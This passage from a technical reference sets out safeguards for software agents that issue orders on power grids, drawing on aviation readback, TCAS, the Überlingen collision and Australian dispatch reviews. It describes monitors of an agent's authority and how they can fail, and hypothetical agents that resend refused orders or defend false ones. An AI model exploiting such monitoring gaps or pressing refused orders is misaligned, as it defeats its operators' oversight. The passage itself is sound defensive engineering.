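| Is it within the issuer's authority? | The agent orders 40 megawatts without the approval it needs | A valid approval token and her own copy of the authority limits |
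| Is it safe from where I stand? | A pump fault means the plant cannot run steadily below 170 megawatts | Her instruments and her own eyes |

Existing procedures mostly address who sent an instruction. An ordinary aviation voice channel carries no proof of who is speaking, so pilots rely on context. Plant operators often know the dispatcher's voice, but software can now imitate a voice, and an agent has no voice of its own to recognise. A digital signature is better evidence, but it shows only which program sent the order, so an order from a misled agent can still carry a valid signature.

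### Readback and three-part communication

When a controller clears an aircraft to a new level, the pilot repeats the level and the aircraft's call sign, and the controller corrects any mistake. Grid operators call their version three-part communication. Under *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (NERC standard COM-002-4), the issuer gives the instruction, the recipient repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, and the issuer confirms that the repetition is correct. If the recipient does not answer or understand, the issuer must take another action. Companies must also decide when an instruction has to include the time, and agree on names for the equipment where their networks meet.

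The protocol is the same in routine operations and in emergencies, although NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that enforcement differs. Some companies add their own precautions. For example, Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, uses radio for switching orders, keeps the telephone as a backup and records both.

#### What readback catches

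Readback is good at catching misheard instructions. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of recordings containing 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back nine of them (0.77 per cent) incorrectly, and controllers corrected seven. That leaves two uncorrected errors, or about one per 585 instructions, though an estimate based on two cases is uncertain.

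Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, cite recordings in which controllers corrected 89 per cent of readback errors on en-route frequencies but only 50 per cent on airport ground frequencies. They also cite a laboratory study in which 5 per cent of instructions led to a wrong readback or a request to repeat when the controller spoke at 156 words a minute, and 12 per cent did at 210. An agent with a synthetic voice can keep to the slower pace even when it is busy.

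A readback that gives numbers without units can leave a misunderstanding undetected. In one report, a controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot replied that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought these were headings, but the pilot meant altitudes, and his descent brought him too close to another aircraft. Every number in an agent's instruction and in the reply should therefore include its unit.

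#### What readback misses

If a controller gives a wrong instruction and the pilot hears it correctly, the pilot's readback will match the instruction. Cardosi and colleagues call the controller's failure to notice the mistake at that point a "hearback type II" error. In one case, a controller meant to give a heading of 050 degrees but gave 200. These errors made up 18 per cent of the 407 communication errors in the 386 incident reports they studied. That share is not an error rate, because people seldom report mistakes that somebody corrects on the spot.

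Some recipients don't read back at all, which accounted for another 25 per cent of the errors. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that the share of full readbacks by pilots in approach control rose from 60 per cent in 1996 to more than 82 per cent in 2004.

### Text clearances by data link

Controllers can also send clearances as text. The crew reads the message on a screen and selects a standard reply, such as "will comply", "unable" or "standby". The message goes to only one aircraft, so a crew cannot accept a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. Similar call signs contributed to 15 per cent of the incidents that Cardosi and colleagues studied.

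Sending instructions as text prevents mishearing but not other errors. Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread a correct one. "Will comply" is also weaker evidence than a readback, because a crew that misreads 340 as 350 sends the same reply as a crew that reads it correctly. Some cockpits can load the clearance into the aircraft's systems directly from the message, which avoids typing errors. For other recipients, the reply form could include a field where they enter the important number themselves.

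Data link is slower than speech. When Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre introduced it for instructions that were not critical to safety, the average exchange took 47 seconds, according to the aviation journalist Learmount. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A fundamental shift away from tactical voice clearances* describes data link as still limited to simple clearances, with no automatic check that the aircraft and the ground have the same flight path.

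### What changes when software issues the instruction

NERC's standard requires recipients to repeat an instruction back only when it is "oral two-party, person-to-person". This rule does not cover an agent's order to a plant operator, whether sent as text or synthetic speech. A separate rule covers messages to several recipients, but it requires confirmation only that at least one of them received the message. A company that uses an agent therefore has to write its own rule, which should require each recipient to repeat the order.

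#### Who hears the readback

The release program can compare a typed readback with the approved order field by field. To check a spoken one, it needs speech recognition, which also makes mistakes. At the Kansas City rate, about 8 out of 1,000 readbacks would be wrong. A recogniser that catches all 8 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct ones raises about 28 alarms, of which about 20 are false. Each false alarm requires a repetition that takes perhaps ten seconds, which is tolerable on a power grid.

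People tend to hear what they expect, and speech recognition software can make the same mistake if it uses the order as a guide. The software should transcribe the reply without access to the order, and a separate program should compare the transcript with the order.

When a recipient reads an instruction back, the person who gave it may realise that she misspoke. Software that compares the readback with the original instruction cannot detect such a mistake, because a wrong instruction repeated correctly still matches. If an instruction could kill someone, the person who approved it should therefore listen to the readback as well.

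#### Whom the recipient can question

A pilot who doubts a clearance asks the controller. A plant operator who doubts an agent's order could ask the agent, but it may fluently defend the order using the same false data that led to it. She needs a named person who understands the order, can see independent evidence and has the power to cancel it.

Someone has to be free to take these calls. Pilots in the Kansas City recordings asked for 2.4 per cent of instructions to be repeated. At that rate, an agent that issues 400 instructions a day would prompt about ten calls, or half an hour's work at three minutes each. Recipients could well question an unfamiliar machine's orders more often, and those calls could well take longer. If nobody answers before the order expires, the order should lapse.

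#### How refusals are handled

Recipients of an agent's instructions need the same limited right to refuse that pilots and plant operators already have, and a refusal should be as easy to send as an acceptance. The reply form should ask for a short reason, such as "equipment fault" or "people in the area", but the refusal should take effect before the recipient gives one.

The refusal must go to a person as well as to the agent. Otherwise, the agent might reword and resend the order until a tired recipient accepted it, just as repeated attempts can get an unsafe order past the pre-issue check. The release program should therefore block every version of a refused order until a dispatcher has spoken to the recipient.

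After a refusal, the dispatcher turns to one of the prepared alternatives. She should not overrule the recipient on facts that only the recipient can see.

### Collision avoidance, where people obey a machine

For decades, airline pilots have taken commands from a machine, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control and intervenes when the usual separation between aircraft has failed.

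#### How TCAS produces a resolution advisory

About once a second, TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the reply's delay gives the distance. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest approach. Two aircraft that are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 14 nautical miles a minute have about 34 seconds left.

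At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look out, about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. To choose a command, it predicts how far apart the aircraft would be after a climb and after a descent. It normally selects the manoeuvre that gives enough vertical distance without crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

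If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate through the aircraft's transponders. The first unit to choose a descent sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to passing above. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The crews do not take part in this exchange, and each sees only the instruction for its own aircraft.

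#### The Überlingen collision

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen even though their equipment had coordinated correctly. Both were at 36,000 feet, a Tupolev with 69 people on board flying west and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots flying north. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
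|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts to tell the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot has just begun to push the nose down |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the climb command. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down" |
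| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction was authentic, correctly heard and within his authority, so only the fourth question could have exposed the danger. The Tupolev's crew had evidence that his picture of the traffic was wrong, because he told them the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, while their own display showed it on the left. But they had only half a minute to weigh this against a direct order from a person.

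The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any commands. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after their TCAS advisory and 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the night staffing described earlier and rules for TCAS that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

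#### The precedence rule

International rules now settle in advance whether a pilot should follow a resolution advisory or a conflicting instruction from the controller. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, the pilot must follow the advisory unless something more dangerous prevents it, such as terrain or a stall. The response must be immediate, according to *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The crew tells the controller about any departure from the clearance and returns to the assigned level once the traffic conflict is over. Until then, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path.

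Delay reduces the separation a pilot can gain by following a collision-avoidance instruction, which favours obeying it at once. The standard model assumes that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react and about 3 more to reach a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 36 seconds' notice, as in the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, a level aircraft would gain about 740 feet. Spending ten seconds discussing whether to believe the system or the controller would reduce that climb by 250 feet.

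Anyone who deploys an agent needs a similar ranking for when its order conflicts with another. A dispatcher's spoken order should normally override the agent's, and protective equipment should override both. The recipient must then report which order she is following, so the other issuer does not keep repeating the overridden one.

#### Measured compliance

Pilots often fail to follow the rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using radar data from more than nine million flight hours over the core of Europe. Correct compliance was as low as a third, depending on the type of advisory and the method of measurement.

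FlightGlobal reported more alarming totals from the first edition of the study. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were correctly following 38 per cent of advisories, not following about 24 per cent, and moving in the opposite direction in 33 per cent. The way compliance was measured explains part of this result. Under the standard model, a pilot in level flight who reacts perfectly to a descend command needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required speed, and so would narrowly fail a test at 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and limited acceleration.

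Late reactions explain only part of the problem. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports a marked improvement after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. An earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, covered by Fortune (2015), found that about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action, and that 36 per cent failed when a second alarm followed the first.

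The radar study did not examine why, and nobody has established the cause, but other work suggests possible reasons. One is that an older command, "adjust vertical speed", did not specify a direction. Learmount describes an Airbus crew who responded to it by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. The current version of TCAS uses "level off" instead. Another possible reason is limited training. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for the rarer advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30 per cent of the time.

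Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested ways to increase compliance. Pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of the test runs. A training programme helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the climb crossed the other aircraft's altitude.

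An agent's designer cannot assume that people will obey a machine just because a rule requires it. If the safety of an instruction depends on prompt obedience, the organisation has to measure whether and how quickly people obey, and use the results in its calculations.

### Obeying first or questioning first

Several features of TCAS justify obeying it without discussion. Questioning an instruction would use up the time available, and the other crew may already be flying the matching manoeuvre. TCAS uses a small set of instructions, which engineers have tested over millions of simulated encounters. The pilot rarely has better information about the other aircraft's altitude than the equipment provides.

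Few of an agent's instructions have all these features. A field crew can see whether a colleague is standing next to a switch, while the agent has only what somebody has recorded. A recipient who has better information and enough time should question the instruction before acting on it. The table applies this rule to four instructions.

| Instruction | Time for questions | What the recipient may know | Rule |
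|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | None | Terrain ahead, an approaching stall | Obey, then report |
| Climb clearance | Seconds | Storms, the aircraft's performance | Read back and comply, or answer "unable" |
| Lower the station by 40 megawatts | Up to 4 minutes | Faults in the plant | Start, and ask while the output falls |
| Open a switch on site | Usually hours | Who is nearby, which equipment is live | Check everything first |

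The third rule works because the plant operator can reverse what she does in the first few minutes of carrying out the order. Suppose the order arrives at 14:05, and she has a doubt that takes 2 minutes to resolve. If she waits, she uses half of the time left before the 14:09 deadline. If she starts at once, the station's output will have fallen by 8 megawatts when she gets her answer, and she can restore that in 2 minutes. She should still wait if her doubt is about the plant's safety.

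Obeying an instruction before checking it also gives an attacker more power. A forged resolution advisory would move an aircraft before anyone questioned it. The less time a recipient has to think, the more thoroughly the organisation must authenticate the message and test the machine that sends it.

### A switching order that a field crew can verify

In this invented example, an agent has written ticket 4471, which takes the northern line out of service for repair. The dispatcher has approved it, and 60 amperes of load have already moved to another circuit. A crew at Eastgate substation receives the third of the ticket's six steps on a tablet. No published standard prescribes this format.

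| Field | Entry | What the crew does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Grid agent, through the release program | The tablet verifies the signature with a key stored before the shift |
| Authority | Line outages with approval, entry valid until 31 March. Approved by the duty dispatcher at 10:02 | The tablet compares the entry with its own copy of the limits and verifies the token |
| Person to question | The duty dispatcher, by name | The crew calls the number on its printed job card |
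| Recipient and place | Crew 7, Eastgate | The crew leader confirms both |
| Step and expiry | Step 3 of 6, valid once, until 10:24 | She compares it with the steps already completed |
| Action | Open disconnector N12 on the northern line | She finds N12 and reads its label |
| Condition to check | Breaker N10 is open | She looks at the mechanical indicator on the breaker |
| Expected result | N12's blades are visibly apart. The line is not yet safe to touch | She stays clear until the crew has tested and earthed the line |
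| If no further order comes | Leave N12 open and stay outside the barrier | The crew knows what to do if the radio fails |

The crew takes the telephone number from the job card because a forger would put his own number in the message. The order contains only one operation, so the crew cannot skip ahead, and they can safely stop once it is done.

Before touching disconnector N12, the crew leader reads the order back by radio. She adds the three-digit code painted on the disconnector and the position of the breaker, neither of which is in the message. If every disconnector has a different code, a crew standing at N21 by mistake will give the wrong one. An ordinary readback would miss that error because the crew could repeat "N12" while looking at N21. The release program compares the reply with its records, and the dispatcher also listens because a mistake could kill someone.

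The crew cannot verify everything. Opening the northern line leaves the southern one carrying 360 amperes, which is within its limit if its true rating is 400 but an overload if it is 340, and nobody at Eastgate can tell which is correct. The rating still has to be verified in the pre-issue check and by the approver.

Suppose the control room's screen shows breaker N10 as open, but the indicator on the breaker itself shows it closed. Opening N12 under load would draw an arc, so the crew leader replies "unable, N10 closed" and leaves N12 alone. The release program cancels the token, holds the remaining three steps and alerts the dispatcher. The agent may propose a new ticket, but it cannot send step 3 again under the old approval. The crew stays outside the barrier while the dispatcher finds out why the screen is wrong.

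## Monitoring instructions after they are issued

At Eastgate, somebody looked at breaker N10, which is how the crew learned it was closed. Most instructions go to places that nobody in the control room can see, so the dispatcher has to work out from measurements whether an instruction took effect. She also needs to know whether the agent is still issuing only the instructions it should. Engineers call both tasks conformance monitoring, so a company can easily buy software for one thinking it also covers the other.

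| | Recipient conformance | Agent conformance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | What the recipient did against what the instruction required | What the agent instructed against its plan, procedures and authority limits |
| Typical fault | A power station ignores an order to raise its output | The agent issues a switching order that nobody approved |
| Evidence | Meters, radar, reports from the recipient | Records of proposals, approvals and orders |
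| Time to detect a fault | Seconds or minutes | Minutes to months |

Recipient conformance does not show whether the agent acted properly, because a station can promptly obey an unauthorised order or ignore a proper one.

### Comparing the response with the instruction

Monitoring software predicts how the recipient of an instruction should respond, compares the prediction with instrument measurements, and raises an alarm when the difference stays above a threshold for long enough. *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2002) takes this method from engineering fault detection and treats an aircraft that departs from its clearance like a machine that has developed a fault.

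An aircraft can depart from its clearance in position, direction or bank angle, and these have different units. Reynolds and Hansman therefore divide each difference by a normal limit, the deviation within which a conforming aircraft stays 95 per cent of the time. The average of the results is the conformance residual:

residual = sum of (|observed − expected| ÷ normal limit) ÷ number of measurements

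A residual above 1 triggers the alarm. In the case study, the normal limits were 0.5 nautical miles to either side of the route and 5 degrees from the expected direction of travel. Suppose an aircraft is 0.2 nautical miles off its route and flying 9 degrees away from the expected direction. Dividing each deviation by its limit gives 0.4 for position and 1.8 for direction. The residual is the average of the two, 1.1, so the alarm sounds. If the residual used position alone, it would be 0.4 and the alarm would not sound.

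In a simulation, an aircraft travelling at 300 knots continued straight where it should have turned. The more information the software had about the aircraft, the sooner it detected the missed turn.

| Measurements used | Seconds from the expected start of the turn to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Position | 23 |
| Position and direction of travel | 8 |
| Position, direction of travel and bank angle | 4 |
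| Position and the direction the autopilot is steering towards | 1 |

The aircraft covers nearly 2 nautical miles in 23 seconds. Position changes last because an aircraft has to bank and then turn before it leaves the old track.

The faster measurements have drawbacks. Bank angle fluctuates in normal flight, which makes false alarms more likely. The autopilot's target gives such an early warning only if the software knows exactly when the turn should begin. In another simulated flight, the aircraft turned 60 seconds late. The bank-angle difference rose twice, first when the aircraft did not bank on time and again when it banked after the model had finished turning.

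Averaging can also hide a large error. An aircraft 0.9 miles off its route but flying parallel to it scores 1.8 for position and 0 for direction, an average of 0.9, so there is no alarm. Reynolds and Hansman mention keeping the differences separate as an alternative, which would let a designer give each one its own threshold.

After the alarm sounds, the same calculation can suggest what the aircraft is doing instead. The software calculates a residual for each of several likely routes, such as straight on or towards a waypoint with a similar name, and discards those that fit badly. For the aircraft that turned late, "straight on" fitted best at first, and the original route fitted best after the turn. These results come from a simulation of one simple route, so the number of seconds will differ elsewhere, but measuring what a recipient is about to do should still be an advantage.

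### How ARGOS checks its clearances

ARGOS, the Maastricht centre's automation project, uses that advantage. Its designers call the method ground-air-ground because the ground system sends a clearance by data link and then compares it with data the aircraft sends back. Hendrickx matches each type of clearance with a different reply from the aircraft.

| Clearance | Data from the aircraft |
|---|---|
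| Climb or descend | The altitude the crew has selected |
| Fly a different route | The route in the flight computer |
| Change the transponder code | The code the transponder is sending |
| Change the radio frequency | A report under a later revision of the data-link standard |

The altitude check can catch misreadings that data-link replies don't reveal, because a crew that misreads 340 as 350 still replies "will comply". In the example from the start of this reference, BAW123 has clearance to climb from 29,000 to 34,000 feet, below AEU666 at 35,000. If its crew selects 35,000 by mistake, the ground software can detect the error a few seconds later, while the aircraft are still nearly 60 miles apart. A monitor that waited for BAW123 to climb 300 feet above its cleared level would raise the alarm after 3 minutes 32 seconds, when the aircraft would be 7 miles apart and 28 seconds from meeting.

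The selected altitude shows only what the crew has set, and a crew flying by hand can depart from it, so ground monitoring must also cover the actual altitude. Route checks need a suitably equipped aircraft. According to ATC Network's *MUAC starts operational use of ATN Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C)*, Maastricht receives planned routes only from equipped aircraft whose operators have registered for the service. For other aircraft, software has to infer the route from radar.

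Power stations could report their settings in the same way. Suppose a plant operator is told to reduce output from 200 megawatts to 160 at 4 megawatts a minute, but she hears 150 and her readback doesn't reveal the error. For the first ten minutes, output falls as instructed. A monitor that reads only the output meter, with a threshold of 6 megawatts, raises the alarm after eleven and a half minutes, when output reaches 154. If the plant's control system reported the target she had entered, the monitor could raise the alarm at once.

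### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a dispatcher tells a station to raise its output from 200 to 260 megawatts over ten minutes, but the output stays at 200. The gap between expected and actual output grows by 6 megawatts a minute, so it reaches a 6-megawatt threshold after about one minute.

The threshold also determines how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. If the typical measurement error (one standard deviation) is 2 megawatts, a 6-megawatt threshold is three times that. With normally distributed errors, about 0.27 per cent of readings from a station that is following its instruction exactly will fall outside the threshold. A check every 4 seconds makes 900 checks an hour, so there will be about 2.4 false alarms an hour (900 × 0.0027).

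Requiring three consecutive readings outside the threshold nearly eliminates false alarms. Their probability falls to 0.0027 cubed, or about one false alarm in six years, and the two extra readings take only 8 seconds. The table compares three thresholds.

| Threshold, megawatts | Time for the gap to reach it, seconds | False alarms from single readings | False alarms with three readings in a row |
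|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 41 an hour | 2 a day |
| 6 | 60 | 2.4 an hour | 1 in six years |
| 8 | 80 | 1 in 18 hours | Practically none |

Waiting for three readings above 6 megawatts before raising an alarm takes about 68 seconds in this example. This is faster than waiting for a single reading above 8 megawatts and produces far fewer false alarms. False alarms matter most in a large control room, where 2.4 an hour at each of 300 stations would add up to about 730 an hour.

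These figures assume that each reading's error is independent of the last, but with real meters it often isn't. If a meter reads 4 megawatts too high for an hour, a further random error of 2 megawatts is enough to cross the threshold, which will happen in about 16 per cent of readings. The rule of three then produces about three false alarms in that hour. The company should therefore estimate its false-alarm rate by running the monitor on recorded data from ordinary days.

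The prediction needs as much care as the threshold. If the station normally takes 90 seconds to start changing its output and the prediction ignores this delay, the gap reaches 9 megawatts after every order and causes an alarm. Including the delay in the prediction prevents these false alarms, but a station that really is stuck then goes unnoticed for two and a half minutes instead of one.

Whether the alarm sounds soon enough depends on the deadline. The 40-megawatt order reached its station at 14:05, and after a minute for the readback, output should start to fall by 4 megawatts a minute. If it doesn't, the gap between predicted and actual output reaches 6 megawatts at 14:07:30, and the alarm sounds 8 seconds later. A replacement order that takes equally long to work must go out by 14:09 to save the line, so the dispatcher has less than a minute and a half to choose one. If the prediction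 included a 90-second starting delay, the alarm would sound too late.

#### Small gaps with a common cause

Faults at several recipients can each stay below the alarm threshold but add up to a large error. If ten stations each produce 4 megawatts too much, none triggers its 6-megawatt alarm, but the grid receives 40 megawatts more than was ordered. When the software adds the ten gaps, the random errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 6.3 megawatts in the total. A 40-megawatt gap is more than six times that, so a second alarm on the total would easily catch it.

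An event in Australia shows why the total matters. On 19 August 2025, one company's faulty forecasts affected several generators at once. The mainland grid's frequency stayed outside its normal band for more than five minutes, according to the operator's report quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025). Frequency is a good check on the total because it depends on the balance of the whole grid, even when an individual forecast or meter is wrong.

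#### Missing measurements

A monitor that receives no data must report that it has none. Some software displays the last value until a new one arrives, so if the data stops while a station is at its instructed 200 megawatts, the station will appear to hold that output exactly. A simple test is to look for readings that do not vary, since a meter with a 2-megawatt random error should never give the same figure for a full minute.

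Such failures are common enough to plan for. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024), a review by the Australian Energy Market Operator, covers 18 incidents in under three years that affected the systems that carry measurements to the operator's control rooms.

### Comparing the agent's instructions with its rules

A separate program has to compare each instruction the agent issues with what the agent was allowed to do, because checking that recipients complied cannot show that an instruction should never have been issued.

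Some of the monitor's rules repeat those of the release program, such as the rule that every order above 5 megawatts needs a valid approval. This repetition can expose a fault in the release program if different people wrote the two programs and the monitor takes its data from the stations' own lists of orders received.

Other rules apply to sequences of orders, and checking each order separately may miss violations. The agent should not reverse its own order to a station ten minutes later without new information, or issue the fourth step of a switching ticket before the third has succeeded. If a dispatcher has approved a plan with Station A at 210 megawatts at three o'clock, an order for 205 megawatts at that time is a deviation even if it is within the authority limits.

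#### Running totals

Under the authority limits, the agent can change Station A's output by a total of at most 15 megawatts from the last schedule that a person approved. The release program enforces this limit by keeping a running total, but a fault can reset that total. Suppose the agent has lowered the output by 12 megawatts when the release program restarts and sets its total to zero. The agent can now lower the output by another 15 megawatts, making 27 in all, and the release program will approve every order. A monitor that calculates its own total from the station's records will raise an alarm as soon as the true total exceeds 15 megawatts.

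The monitor should track both the net change in output and the total change regardless of direction. If the agent raises the station's output by 5 megawatts and then lowers it by 5, and does this twenty times in an afternoon, the net change is zero, but the total is 200 megawatts and the plant may suffer wear.

#### Drift

An agent's behaviour can change gradually without breaking any rule, perhaps because the vendor has updated the model or the grid has changed. Factories detect gradual changes with a cumulative sum. Each day, the software adds the amount by which a count exceeds a reference value, or subtracts any shortfall, and keeps the sum from falling below zero.

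Suppose the agent normally issues about 10 orders a day at the maximum size of 5 megawatts, and that count typically varies by 3. The company sets the reference at 13 and the alarm at 15.

| Day | Orders at the maximum size | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 | 19 | 18, alarm |

An alarm that sounded only when one day's count passed 20 would have missed this change. The cumulative sum does not reveal the cause, which may be harmless, such as a week of windy weather. Operators can check whether the agent itself has changed by giving it a fixed set of recorded situations again and comparing its answers with those from a month ago.

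Other measures that deserve the same treatment are the share of proposals that the pre-issue check rejects, the number of questions recipients ask, and the share of orders issued under an emergency exception.

### Checking the procedure with process mining

Process mining uses an organisation's computer logs to reconstruct how it works. One process mining method, conformance checking, compares the logged steps of each case with a model of the correct procedure. In a control room, each order is a case, and the procedure might be to propose, check, approve, issue and read back the order.

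The best-known calculation, which Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst published in 2008, works like a board game. The software puts a counter at the start. Each logged step consumes the counter left by the step before it and produces one for the next step. If the counter that a step needs is not there, the software adds it and records it as missing. At the end it removes the final counter and records any others as left over. (Process miners call the counters tokens, but they have nothing to do with approval tokens.) The fitness of the log is

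fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − left over ÷ produced)

A fitness of 1 means that the log matches the procedure exactly.

| Logged steps | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Left over | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose, check, approve, issue, read back | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Propose, check, issue, read back | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Propose, check, approve, issue | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
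| Propose, check, issue, approve, read back | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Fitness scores do not reflect how serious a deviation is. An order without approval scores the same as one without a readback, and an order approved only after it went out scores slightly better than either. Averaging over many orders obscures serious deviations further. If one order in 400 skips approval, the whole log still has a fitness of 0.9996, which looks excellent in a monthly report. A company should have the software list every order that deviates and identify the step at fault, and use the overall score to compare months.

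The clocks also have to agree. If the station's clock is 40 seconds slow, its readback may appear in the log before the order itself, and the software will report a deviation that never happened.

### How Australia reviews suspicious dispatch runs

The five-minute dispatch programs described at the beginning issue far too many targets for anyone to read. AEMO, which runs such a program for eastern and southern Australia, uses an automatic test to pick out suspicious runs, which a person then reviews. Supervisors of an agent face the same problem and can draw on many years of published results from the Australian arrangement.

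The test checks indirectly for a "manifestly incorrect input", such as a false measurement, by comparing the results of each run with those of the run before. A false input that matters should cause a sudden jump in the results. According to the AEMC, which makes the market's rules, the original proposal covered any value the program uses except market participants' bids and offers.

AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) gives the thresholds that applied from December 2023. Prices are in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, and the comparisons with 20 dollars use absolute values.

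| Result | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Price, if both runs are above 20 dollars | A change of more than 3 times the smaller price (4 times in Tasmania) |
| Price, if either run is at 20 dollars or below | A change of more than 60 dollars (80 in Tasmania) |
| Flow between two regions | A change of more than 100 to 500 megawatts, depending on the link and direction |
| Reserves needed to control frequency | More than 500 megawatts for any one service |

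An unusual price triggers a review only if the flow into or out of the region has also jumped, or if the region has no exchange with its neighbours. The limit on reserves applies separately.

On 2 January 2021, the test flagged a run in which the price in South Australia rose from minus 100.54 to 31.97 dollars and the flow to Victoria changed by 177 megawatts. The price change of 132.51 dollars was 4.1 times the smaller price in absolute terms, and the flow change exceeded the link's threshold at the time, 150 megawatts. The cause was only that generators had changed their offers.

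#### What the reviewers do

When the test flags a run, AEMO notifies the market that the prices are not final, and a human reviewer has 30 minutes to decide whether an input was wrong. If the reviewer decides that one was, the prices from the last unflagged run replace the suspect ones. If the reviewer doesn't decide in time, the original prices stand. Later runs are also under review until the reviewer decides or the 30 minutes are up.

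The review corrects only the prices, and the generators have already followed their targets by the time the reviewer has looked. Automatic acceptance is a reasonable default for prices because traders need certainty. It would be a poor default for an agent, since a lack of time to examine a suspicious instruction does not justify letting the agent issue more like it.

NEMMCO, AEMO's predecessor, wanted a person to make the decision. It said that it was very difficult to distinguish a wrong result from an unusual but correct one using software, but that control room staff could normally do so "reliably and quickly".

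#### The record

The figures for 2021 do not support confidence that reviewers will catch wrong inputs. AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports that the test flagged 616 runs, of which 5 had a wrong input. Reviewers caught 2 of the 5 and accepted the other 3. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 77 per cent. But less than 1 per cent of the flagged runs had a wrong input, so reviewers had little reason to expect an error.

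Two of the three mistakes happened on 24 January, after the control room lost some of its measurements. In one of those runs, Queensland's price jumped from 427 to 2,173 dollars. The third happened three days later, after someone inadvertently disabled a protection scheme on the undersea cable to Tasmania, and Tasmania's price rose from 34 to 1,279 dollars. Prices in this market also jump this much for ordinary reasons, so the reviewers could not tell from the price alone that something was wrong.

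During 2021 AEMO also reviewed the flags from 2020 and judged the test ineffective because so many were false alarms. In July 2022 it relaxed the flow thresholds for two links. The threshold for the link between South Australia and Victoria rose from 150 to 300 megawatts, so the run of 2 January would no longer be flagged. The three runs that reviewers wrongly accepted would still be flagged, because flows also jumped on other links whose thresholds had not changed. In those cases, at least, the change would have reduced the reviewers' work without hiding an error.

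The limit on reserves worked less well at first. AEMO added it in December 2023, after two input errors in 2022 affected reserve prices without triggering the existing test. During the consultation, Brook (2023) of the Australian Energy Council, an industry body, asked for a limit of 550 megawatts to balance false alarms against missed errors. In March and April 2026, line outages in New South Wales kept the requirement above 500 megawatts for long periods. AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026) counts 6,650 automatic notices between 1 January and 7 April, or about 69 a day. Flows on the affected links regularly exceeded 800 megawatts, so the 550-megawatt limit Brook proposed would hardly have helped. After complaints from the industry, AEMO raised the limit to 1,000 megawatts on 28 April.

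A threshold that suits an intact network can fail as soon as a line is out of service. AEMO appears to have reached this conclusion, because its *Amendment of Trigger Thresholds in Automated Procedures Consultation* (2026) included temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions along with changes to price and flow limits. AEMO published its decision on 23 September 2026, so some of the 2023 thresholds in the table are out of date.

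#### What a designer can copy

The most useful part of the Australian arrangement is that AEMO must review the test's effectiveness at least once each calendar year. AEMO's *Effectiveness of MII Procedures* lists a report for every year from 2011 to 2025. The 2021 report includes a table of flagged runs with the size of each jump, the reviewer's decision and the cause established afterwards. A company using an agent could keep a similar table for its own alarms and use it to reset the thresholds.

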